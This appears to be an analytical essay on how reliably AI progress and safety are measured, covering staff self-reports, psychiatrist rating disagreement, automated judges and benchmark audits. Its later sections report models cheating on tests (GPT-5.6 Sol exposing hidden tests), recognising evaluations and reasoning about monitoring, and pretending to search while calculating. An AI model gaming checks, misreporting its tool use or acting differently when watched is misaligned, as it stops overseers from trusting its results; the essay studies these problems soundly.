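The amount of code can also be a misleading measure of productivity. In METR's first trial, developers wrote 47% more code per hour of expected work when they could use AI, although they took longer to finish. That difference could be chance, but an evaluator who counted only code would have concluded that AI made them more productive. The Decoder reports that human code review is now the bottleneck at Anthropic, which is another reason more code need not speed up research equally. Kwa's central estimate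 of *U* is about 2.5, but he estimates that it falls to between 1.84 and 2.08 if AI-written code is 1.83 times as long for the same function.

Anthropic's threshold concerns overall progress, which also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a rough formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of progress rises with *U*^0.55 if computing power stays the same. The last column of this table shows the formula's results for several estimates.

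| Estimate | Increase per researcher | Implied pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post from early 2026 (engineering only) | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| Needed for a doubling | 3.5 times | 2.0 times |
| Anthropic staff, median self-report in March 2026 | 4 times | 2.1 times |

The estimates measure slightly different things, and the exponent of 0.55 is a judgement. Even so, if the staff's answers were accurate, Anthropic would be just over its threshold, and if they were more than 14% too high, it would be below. In METR's first trial, the developers overestimated their speed with AI by about 49%. An error of that size would reduce the staff's figure from 4 to 2.7, and the pace of progress to 1.7 times.

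In April 2026, Anthropic concluded that the speed-up in its progress from AI was "well short of" a doubling. This seems plausible, but the company has not published how it reached that conclusion. Outsiders can't tell how much it discounted its staff's reports, and the conclusion could depend on that discount.

### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced another measure, the share of its AI research at each of six levels of automation, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. At this level, the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at this level or the one below, where the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. None of the work was fully autonomous.

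The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes how Anthropic built the index (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). The company took about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents from July, and grouped them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude investigated how staff did the tasks and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then assigned the levels.

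Claude may therefore judge its own model family too generously, as Gemini seems to have done in the study of psychological safety. Human ratings of a random sample of the tasks would show whether it does, especially if the raters hadn't seen Claude's judgements.

Even perfectly accurate ratings would not measure how much time AI saves. A developer in METR's first trial could have let AI lead a task and still taken longer than without it. Anthropic also published counts that don't depend on ratings, such as the roughly 30,000 agents at work on its most-used internal platform at any one time. These counts measure how much the company uses AI, but not how much faster its research has become.

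### Whether to rely on these measures

The best argument for using the company's own measures is that nobody outside the company can see as much. Staff notice when a model chooses a bad experiment or needs constant correction, and few tests cover this. The trend in the index is more credible than its level, because a constant bias in Claude's ratings would partly cancel out in comparisons over time, and a rise from below 1% to 26% is probably too large to come from small changes in that bias. Staff surveys, code output and the index all suggest that AI's role is growing, although each has different weaknesses.

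Agreement among the three measures is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same change in habits could raise all of them. People who enjoy working with AI may give it more tasks, merge more code and feel faster, whether or not the research advances. Judging whether a threshold has been crossed also requires an accurate estimate of the level of acceleration, and METR's first trial found that people can misjudge the level while correctly judging where AI helps more.

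Self-reports are not a reliable upper limit on how much AI speeds up staff. The survey on Opus 4.6 had features that could have pushed answers down, and METR's staff may have lowered theirs after learning about the earlier error. Overestimates would be safer than underestimates, because they would make a company act too early rather than too late. If staff always overestimated, a low answer would also be strong evidence that the threshold was still some way off.

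Staff judgement is good enough to show a company where AI is changing its work and when to investigate further, but it is too uncertain to rule out that a threshold has been crossed when estimates are as close to it as those in the table above. METR recommends surveying managers or productivity researchers, who may be less biased about AI's value than the people using it, and tracking direct signs of progress such as algorithmic efficiency. It has also suggested offering survey respondents a real chance of losing AI for a month, to find out how much they value it. Anthropic could adapt this by randomly choosing a few willing teams to work without AI for a short time and comparing their progress with their own estimates. The sample would be small and the volunteers unusual, but even a rough figure for the staff's error would be a better basis for formally combining the two kinds of evidence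 than data on 16 developers from 2025.

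## Expert ratings of model answers where no instrument exists

METR could compare how fast software developers believed they had worked with the times they had logged. Evaluators have no similar measurement for a chatbot's answer to someone who is thinking about suicide. The harm may take months to appear and may depend on much else in the person's life, and it would be unethical to run a trial that gave people in crisis bad answers. Evaluators therefore ask clinicians to rate the answers and treat the ratings as the reference value. AI developers train models on such ratings and check automated judges against them, so a mistake by the clinicians can affect both the models and the judges.

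When a judge disagrees with the clinicians, no measured result can show which side is wrong. Evaluators can only check how much the clinicians agree with each other. If they agree poorly, one clinician's rating is a weak standard to compare anything else against.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) wrote messages from imaginary users whose symptoms ranged from mild to severe, and collected 360 answers from four models. Three psychiatrists with 4 to 13 years of clinical experience rated every answer on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written it. Beforehand, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales and discussing practice ratings.

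The table gives the intraclass correlation (ICC) for one psychiatrist and for the average of all three. The last column gives the ICC for a panel of thirty, estimated with the Spearman–Brown formula.

| Factor | One psychiatrist | Average of three | Average of thirty (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
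| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.56 | 0.93 |

By a common guideline, reliability below 0.40 is poor, and a single psychiatrist's ratings fell below that on every factor. Averaging the ratings of 30 psychiatrists would give a fairly repeatable result even for boundaries if the other 27 resembled these three, but each psychiatrist's own ratings would be no more reliable.

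The ICCs are low partly because the answers were similar, and the ICC falls when the rated items are much alike. On the two harm factors, where 5 means no harm, one psychiatrist's average ratings were 4.73 and 4.78, which leaves few real differences for raters to agree about. If the set had included more answers that were plainly dangerous, the ICCs would probably have been higher even if the psychiatrists had judged no better.

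The psychiatrists' poor agreement on every factor is much better established than the differences between topics. Jafari and colleagues emphasise that the psychiatrists disagreed most where the stakes were highest. The mean absolute deviation among the three ratings of an answer was 0.60 points for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). However, the deviation was marginally higher for hallucinations than for suicide (0.602 against 0.598), and the topics span only 0.14 points on a five-point scale. If there were no real difference between suicide and ADHD, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, but these topics are near opposite ends of a list of ten, and comparing extremes makes a chance difference easier to find.

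### Disagreement of principle or rating error

The psychiatrists differed consistently. On boundaries, psychiatrist A gave an average rating of 3.82 and psychiatrist C gave 2.13. Across all factors, A gave the higher score in 52% of comparisons and C in 15%, whereas careless slips would have gone in both directions about equally often.

In interviews after the rating, each psychiatrist described a good answer differently. Psychiatrist A first asked whether the answer could hurt someone. B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and counted a safe but cold answer as a failure. C put the most weight on cultural context. C also gave high marks for boundaries only when the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, whereas A required only that the answer suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

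Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies, and that better measurement cannot reconcile them. Stanford University's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing* quotes Jafari as saying that it makes no difference whether the panel has 3, 10 or 1,000 experts. It also reports that the researchers polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, who split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness. The poll suggests that the disagreement is not limited to three people, but it doesn't show what causes it.

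Two psychiatrists can share the same idea of a good answer and still differ consistently in their ratings because one is stricter. The study had only one psychiatrist for each philosophy, so it can't separate the effect of the philosophy from that person's habits. Doing so would require several psychiatrists for each philosophy, to test whether those who share one agree more with each other than with the rest. Each psychiatrist also rated each answer only once, so the study didn't measure how often they would have contradicted themselves. Because the interviews came after the ratings, some of the reasons the psychiatrists gave may be explanations they worked out later.

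The wording of the boundaries scale could explain much of the largest gap. A score of 2 is for an answer that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, and a 4 is for one that states its role clearly and recommends professional care when needed. An answer that has no disclaimer but refers the user to a doctor fits half of each description. C seems to have based the score on the missing disclaimer, giving a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, while A seems to have based it on the referral. If the scale had asked separately whether the answer identified itself as AI and whether it recommended help, A and C would probably have agreed on both. They would still have disagreed about whether a chatbot must always identify itself, but that disagreement of principle is much narrower than a clash of clinical philosophies, and a developer could settle it with a written policy.

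Two further arguments for the stronger claim are doubtful. The rubric defines 5 as no foreseeable harm, so C's high harm scores make C the most lenient of the three about harm on the printed scale. Jafari and colleagues instead read those scores as a sign that C considered the answers more harmful than the others did, in line with C's strictness elsewhere. They also take the negative Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries, −0.203, to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high the others scored low, but a large constant gap in strictness is enough to make alpha negative. The ICC for the same ratings is slightly positive, which it would not be if the psychiatrists had tended to rank the answers in opposite orders.

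Raters of single answers can also disagree because they have to imagine the user, which is a separate cause from carelessness or principle. The psychiatrists saw only one message and one reply. B pointed out that another rater might imagine a different person, for whom the same reply could be harmful. Giving the user's age, history and support at home might remove some of this disagreement, but it would not remove all of it, because psychiatrists also disagree about real patients. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of the main American diagnostic manual in which kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis.

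The study is therefore good evidence that trained people can reach different scores with the same rubric, but weaker evidence that they always would. Jafari and colleagues describe it as an existence proof that needs replication with other panels.

If experts disagree partly on principle, a larger panel makes the average rating more repeatable but doesn't resolve the disagreement. Suppose half of all psychiatrists give answers without a disclaimer a 2, and the other half give them a 4. The average of 1,000 psychiatrists will be very close to 3 every time, although none of them would give a 3. The average would also shift if the developer recruited more from one half than the other.

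Such an average can still be useful. If a model both identifies itself as AI and recommends help, every expert might give its answer a 4, and a model trained on the averages would then learn to do both. Jafari's objection that averaging steers a model towards nobody's ideal is stronger where satisfying one expert means failing another, as it might if B found repeated disclaimers cold.

### How automated judges differ from experts

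Experts can agree much better than these psychiatrists did. In *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three specialists in chemical and biological safety scored 50 attempts to talk a model past its safeguards and 50 answers to technical questions with dangerous uses. They scored the attempts for defence, meaning how well the model resisted, and the answers for harm, meaning how usable the dangerous content was. The single-rater ICC was 0.91 for defence and 0.85 for harm, even though one specialist scored about 10 points lower than the other two on a 100-point scale. The conversations ranged from safe to clearly unsafe, and such large differences are easier to agree on, so the contrast with the psychiatrists can't be credited entirely to biology being a more exact subject.

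The automated judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, ranked the items in roughly the same order as the experts' average, with rank correlations of 0.78 for defence and 0.63 for harm. But its scores were higher than the experts' by an average of 23.8 points on defence and 18.4 points on harm. The inflated defence scores make models look safer than the experts thought, while the inflated harm scores make them look more dangerous. The limits of agreement for defence ran from −28 to +75 points, so the judge's defence score for a single conversation was a poor guide to the experts' score.

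The judge's error also varied with severity. On defence, it averaged 17 points for conversations the judge rated safe, 31 for borderline ones and 40 for unsafe ones. If a developer subtracted 24 points from every score, the safe conversations would score about 7 points too low and the unsafe ones 16 points too high. On harm, the gap was smallest for the answers experts considered most harmful, so the judge mainly overstated the harm of milder answers. Correcting such a judge requires expert scores across the whole range of severity.

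Jin and colleagues use the judge, GPT-4o mini, only to rank models, so an error that is the same for every model doesn't affect their results. But on harm, GPT-4o mini scored OpenAI's models 7.9 points above the average of other judges, and other companies' models only 1.4 to 2.6 points above it. The twelve models' harm scores span only 8.6 points, so an extra five or six points for OpenAI's models could reorder much of the ranking.

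When experts disagree, the choice of which expert to use as the reference changes the size of a model judge's error and sometimes its direction. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message from 50 medical conversations and gave the shortened conversations to four models. A good answer would acknowledge the gap or ask about it instead of giving confident advice. Afrasyab, also a physician, and two independent clinicians marked 50 of the answers without knowing which model had written them. The four models then judged the same answers.

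| Rater | Answers marked appropriate |
|---|---|
| Stricter clinician | 52% |
| Afrasyab | 54% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% |
| More lenient clinician | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84% |

All four AI judges were clearly more permissive than the stricter clinician, by 14 to 32 percentage points. Only GPT-5.5 was clearly more permissive than the other clinician, and Grok was slightly stricter than that clinician. The two clinicians agreed on 37 of the 50 answers, with a kappa of 0.47, so measuring the judges' leniency requires first deciding which clinician was right.

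Poorly made test items caused some of the confusion. The 50 answers came from 33 shortened conversations, and Afrasyab found that 14 of these could still be answered after the cut. Seven were rewriting or administrative tasks, where asking for more clinical detail would be pointless. But these items do not explain the judges' leniency. The judges' average approval rate was 29 points above the human majority's on answers to clinical questions that did lack information, compared with 21 points across all answers.

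The stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of the 31 answers that all four judges approved. Accepting an answer when at least two judges approved it gave a kappa of 0.30 with this clinician, while requiring all four gave 0.56, about the same as Grok alone. These estimates are too uncertain to rank the rules, but the study provides no evidence that pooling judges improves agreement with clinicians.

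The choice of judge also changed how the models ranked. On the full set of 200 answers, GPT-5.5 rated 14% of its own as overconfident, while the other three judges put the figure at 30%. Using their ratings instead of its own moved GPT-5.5 from second best to close to last.

Even a careful check of a judge against experts on one model's answers may not hold for the next model. How much the psychiatrists disagreed depended on which model's answers they were reading, and their disagreement on boundaries was largest for GPT-5. A developer should therefore repeat at least part of the check when the model changes.

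### Why a judge can match a panel better than its members do

Contrary to what Jin and colleagues write, a judge can agree with the experts' consensus more closely than the experts agree with each other. The consensus is an average, and averaging removes much of what is personal to each expert.

In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026), sixteen practising managers and one automated judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored a model's decisions in ten business scenarios on four criteria, from 1 to 5. The judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.715 with the managers' average scores. The average correlation between two managers' scores was only 0.158.

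Suppose each manager's score consists of a view that all the managers share and a personal part. A comparison of two managers includes both of their personal parts in full. Averaging 16 managers reduces the variance of the personal part to a sixteenth, so a judge compared with the average faces much less noise. Its expected correlation with the average is

*r* = *q*√*R*ₙ

where *q* is the judge's correlation with the shared view and *R*ₙ is the reliability of the panel's average from the Spearman–Brown formula. With 16 managers and a single-rater reliability of 0.158, *R*ₙ is 0.75, so even a judge that followed the shared view perfectly would reach only about 0.87.

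A single manager's *q* is √0.158, or 0.40, so one manager would correlate with the average of the other 15 at about 0.34. That is a fairer comparison for the judge than 0.158, and the judge still did about twice as well.

The same formula shows how much of a judge's shortfall comes from disagreement among the experts. In FUSE, the three specialists agreed so well that a perfect judge could have reached about 0.98 on defence and 0.97 on harm. The actual judge reached 0.78 and 0.63, so the specialists' disagreements explain almost none of the gap. On boundaries, a perfect judge would reach only about 0.47 against the average of the three psychiatrists' ratings, so an evaluator could easily reject a good judge because the psychiatrists' ratings were unreliable.

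The managers' study is a limited guide to safety work. It covered business decisions, and each rater's 40 scores came from only ten scenarios, so they are not independent observations. The managers gave high marks to nearly everything, averaging 4.58, and this small variation helps explain why their scores correlated so poorly with each other. The judge averaged 3.53 and came within one point of the managers' average on only 23 of the 40 scores. Although the judge's scores correlated well with the managers' average, a developer with a pass mark of 4 would have got very different decisions from the judge and the managers.

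An automated judge that matches the panel also misses what the panel misses. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) examined replies to people who were venting or asking for advice on Reddit, looking for replies that endorsed the user's own account of events or of who was to blame. Such replies can sound supportive while making a conflict worse. A majority vote of lay raters found only 60% of the cases that both clinically trained raters had identified. Two automated judges largely agreed with the trained raters. A judge chosen for its agreement with the lay raters would probably have missed many of those cases, and its high correlation with their ratings would not have revealed this.

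### Clearer rubrics, adjudication and separate labels

Clearer rubrics help when raters interpret the question differently. *VERA-MH* (2026) divides the safety of a chatbot's replies to people at risk of suicide into five dimensions, such as whether the chatbot asks clarifying questions about the risk and whether it guides the user to human help. In a validation study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), agreement between four automated judges and the clinicians' consensus on simulated conversations ranged from 0.77 to 0.82. This suggests that a stable reference value is possible even for suicide, which was among the topics on which the three psychiatrists disagreed most. The evidence is indirect, though, because a consensus may not show how far apart the clinicians were.

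Raters tend to agree more on whether something is present than on how good it is. The three judges that Keeman and Keeman compared had an alpha of 0.80 on whether a user was in crisis, but only 0.24 on empathy. Chi and colleagues therefore ask first whether a behaviour occurs, and then how strong it is. This shows whether two raters disagree about what the reply contains or about how serious it is.

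A rubric can also produce agreement by deciding the disputed point in advance. If any answer without a disclaimer must score 2, A and C will give such an answer the same score, even though A still thinks the disclaimer is unnecessary. This is acceptable if the developer says who made the rule and why, but the high ICC would show only that the raters followed the rule, which could still be wrong.

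Better instructions do not always bring experts into close agreement. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), which tests chatbots' conversations with adolescents about mental health, three clinicians reached an alpha of only 0.55 after two calibration sessions. They often disagreed about whether a criterion applied at all. *SAFE-Teen* attributes the disagreement to differences in values but cites Jafari and colleagues for that explanation, so it provides little independent evidence of the cause.

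In adjudication, raters discuss the items they scored differently and agree on a final score. This works well when someone has missed a sentence or misunderstood the task, as the OECD's computer scientists had with the numeracy questions. Jafari and colleagues oppose adjudication for their psychiatrists because it assumes that discussion can uncover a right answer, when it may only produce conformity.

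Their objection does not justify ruling out all discussion. Raters could score independently, then discuss only the large gaps and record the reason for each. They could correct a score if the gap came from an oversight or an unclear criterion, and keep both scores if they wanted different things from the chatbot. Keeping the original scores as well would let others look for signs that raters had deferred to the most senior person.

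Reporting the spread of expert ratings takes very little effort, and evaluators should do it whichever other remedy they choose. Jafari and colleagues recommend publishing the reliability of each factor and treating strong disagreement as a reason for human review or more cautious behaviour by the model. Even with the spread reported, someone still has to decide whether to release a model when three experts score one of its answers 2, 4 and 5.

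The most far-reaching option is to keep the labels separate. Raters state their clinical approach before they begin, and the developer keeps a score for each approach instead of combining them. A crisis line could then give more weight to clinicians who put immediate safety first. The developer of a general chatbot can't choose so easily, because they don't know whether the next user is in danger or just curious. Developers must also decide whose approaches to include, and patients or carers might add some that no psychiatrist holds.

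Separate labels for each approach need a larger panel than the three raters who prompted the proposal, because with three raters each label would come from only one person. If psychiatrists who shared an approach agreed with each other at an ICC of 0.5, the average of four psychiatrists' ratings would have a reliability of 0.80, so three approaches would need 12 psychiatrists. If psychiatrists who shared an approach agreed no better than A, B and C did, the approaches would not explain the disagreement, and there would be little reason to keep separate labels.

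## Errors in the instruments and how experts find them

The psychiatrists who rated chatbot answers had no measured result to check their ratings against. Even when a measured result exists and differs from an expert's estimate, either could be wrong. If an expert says that a model can do 80% of some kind of work and a test gives 60%, the expert may be 20 points too high, the test may be 20 points too low, or each may be off by 10. To find out which, someone has to look at the individual tasks.

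A test can go wrong in four main ways. Its scoring can fail a right answer or pass a wrong one. Its tasks can differ from the work that evaluators care about. It can have too few hard tasks to distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. Finally, the model can behave differently because it detects that it is being tested, or pass without doing the task. More careful scoring helps only with scoring errors and some cases where the model passes without doing the task.

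### Audits of coding and mathematics tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real software problems. Each problem has hidden tests, and a model passes only if its code passes all of them. To select the problems in 2024, OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidates and kept the 500 that seemed sound.

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were responsible. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. At least 59.4% of the problems, or 82, had serious faults in the tests or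 the description. In 49 of them, the tests required details that a good solution didn't need. For example, one problem's tests required a function called "get_annotation", but that name wasn't in the description, so working code that used another name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that a model often failed, and faulty tests are one reason for failing. If *q* is the share of faulty problems among the other 362, the overall rate is (82 + 362*q*)/500. This is 16.4% if *q* is zero and 23.6% if *q* is 10%. It reaches 59.4% only if the other problems are faulty at the same rate, which is unlikely, because o3 solved them consistently, so their tests must accept at least one solution.

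Tests that let bad code through would mostly be among those 362 problems, however, and an audit of failures could hardly find them. METR (2026) looked for this opposite error in a March study. According to The Decoder, four developers who maintain three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. METR cautions that the result doesn't show a basic limit on what the AI can do, because it had no chance to revise its work after feedback, as a human developer would. Maintainers may also reject working code because it is hard to maintain, which the tests were never meant to measure. Experts could therefore point to real faults in the same benchmark to argue that a model is either better or worse than its score.

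Models had also seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which are worth 6.2 percentage points. On one of them, its written reasoning referred to the release in which the project added the option that the hidden tests required. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for signs that they had seen the problems before, and all of them could reproduce the solution or exact wording of some problems.

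OpenAI advised developers to use SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that advice after a second audit, described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents that could run the code then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher who read their summaries judged 200 to be broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own view from the description, the tests and the reference solution before looking at the filter's analysis. They judged 249 to be broken.

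The best score on these tasks was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks were sound, so the best model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some of these probably had tests that were too lax. The engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for only 4.1%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because models were cheating by copying solutions from the projects' histories.

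The table compares these audits with a correction of FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems. The counts for SWE-bench Verified and the total for FrontierMath are calculated from the published percentages and changes.

| Benchmark | Tasks examined | Faulty | Share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 that o3 often failed | 82 | At least 16% |
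| SWE-bench Pro (agents and a researcher) | 286 of 731 that a filter flagged | 200 | At least 27% |
| SWE-bench Pro (engineers) | The same 286 | 249 | At least 34% |
| FrontierMath | All 350 | 147 | 42% |

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro is broken. This figure lies between its two counts and assumes that the filter missed few broken tasks. Reviewing a random sample of the 445 tasks that the filter passed would test this assumption.

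FrontierMath shows that checking a random sample isn't enough if the reviewers miss faults. Epoch AI, which made the benchmark, had expert mathematicians give a random sample of problems a second review, and they found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a new AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records that, after human checking, it corrected 135 problems and removed 12. If both reviews counted the same things as errors, the mathematicians had caught only about one faulty problem in eight. They may have used a narrower definition, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

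Wrong answer keys can also make problems seem too hard for AI. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI assumed that 10% of the problems were faulty and concluded that another 20% were probably beyond the models of the time. If a third of the problems had fatal errors, those errors alone could account for both groups. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models much the same. The rise from 40% to 94%, which was faster than many forecasters expected, may therefore be partly due to the corrected answers.

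### Too few hard tasks

A test can place a model's ability only between tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little evidence for an upper limit on its ability. The 95% interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. The Decoder counts only five of METR's 228 tasks as taking 16 hours or more, so one scoring error among them matters a great deal.

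Broken tasks also limit the success rate that models can reach. One of the original METR paper's main authors notes that if faulty tasks kept every model's success rate below 98%, the measured task length at which models succeed 99% of the time would be zero for all of them.

METR has since added harder tasks, in an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the additions include much longer tasks and open-ended ones that no program can score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers rated none of them useful. Tasks like this raise the ceiling on what METR can measure, but experts have to score the results.

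### How METR scored cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

Even METR's automatically scored tasks depend on judgement when a model cheats. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden methods instead of solving the task. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic software for running agents. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

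METR looks for cheating with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious attempts and decide how to score them. GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon varied by a factor of more than 20 depending on the scoring rule. The last column of the table shows how each rule would treat an invented task on which a model made six attempts, with two honest successes, two honest failures and two cases of cheating.

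| Cheating counts as | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Success rate on the invented task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 33% |
| No attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 50% |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not reported | 67% |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This is sensible for measuring how often the model did the task as instructed, but it probably understates what the model could have done, since it might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Counting cheating as success probably overstates it, because finding the answer in a hidden file doesn't show that the model could have produced it. Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated would be fair if it cheated at random, but would make it look too capable if it cheated mostly on tasks that were hard for it.

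METR considers none of the three values robust. All of them depend on how much of the cheating it detected, and METR thinks the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. The highest value is far beyond the range METR's tasks can measure. Ignoring the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, so the resulting interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. Even the 11.3-hour figure, which is within METR's usual range, has an interval that extends to 40 hours and doesn't include the uncertainty about how to count cheating attempts.

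METR instead relied on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the company under evaluation. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. This expert judgement replaced a failed measurement. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

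### Testing on real conversations

GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules of a test openly enough for METR to notice. A model that behaves well only because it recognises a test is harder to catch. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or ordinary use. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. It recognised most of the tests from exam-style questions and similar cues. In tests of whether a model cheats or schemes, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being monitored or scored in 62% to 76% of attempts, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

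Standard safety tests also use prompts that evaluators chose because they are difficult, so the results don't show how often a model will misbehave with ordinary users. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, try to solve both problems with a method called Deployment Simulation:

1. They take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove information that identifies the users, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
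2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. An automated judge with fixed instructions counts known kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. The share of replies with each kind is the forecast for the new model.
5. After the release, the same judge scores real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the results with the forecast.

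The simulation method was tested on three releases, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, with about 1.3 million conversations. For types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for OpenAI's standard tests, which consist of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.

The percentages represent 12 correct predictions out of 13 for the simulation and 7 out of 13 for the standard tests. They cover only forbidden content, such as hate or sexual material, because the standard tests have no results for lying and similar behaviour. Three of the tests' six misses were for extremist content, where no model gave a bad reply to the test prompts, so the tests could not predict a change in either direction. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the tests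 in seven. Over all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the tests in 16. This much smaller advantage is a better guide to what a developer could expect, because nobody can know before a release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5.

Forecasting the actual rate of a behavior was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. But for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming every rate would stay at the previous model's level. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. The previous model's rate was 11, so assuming no change would have been much closer.

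To find the cause of such errors, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. The users' messages were the same, so any difference from its real behaviour had to come from the simulation. These differences explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Imperfect copies of the tools and software the model normally uses therefore mattered more than changes in what users asked, and engineers can probably improve those copies.

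OpenAI ran this study itself, using data that outsiders can't inspect. Nine of the 13 cases come from releases the researchers analysed in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they revised their forecasts after the release but before looking at the results. They also corrected two mistakes after seeing the results, and both corrections made their method look worse, which suggests honest reporting. A remaining weakness is that the same automated judge scored the simulated and the real replies. If it misses half of all lies in both, the forecast will look accurate even though the true rate is twice the measured one. The comparison therefore tests whether the conversations are representative, but not whether the scoring is right.

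Outsiders can run a weaker version of the simulation. Williams and colleagues repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Neither version can replace tests for rare disasters. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including it.

### What to do when expert and instrument disagree

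If a panel of engineers expects a model to solve 80% of a set of problems and it scores 60%, evaluators should first check that both figures use the same definition of solving a problem. The engineers may be thinking of code that a maintainer would accept, while the benchmark counts code that passes the tests. If the definitions match, the methods in these audits suggest a procedure for deciding which figure is wrong.

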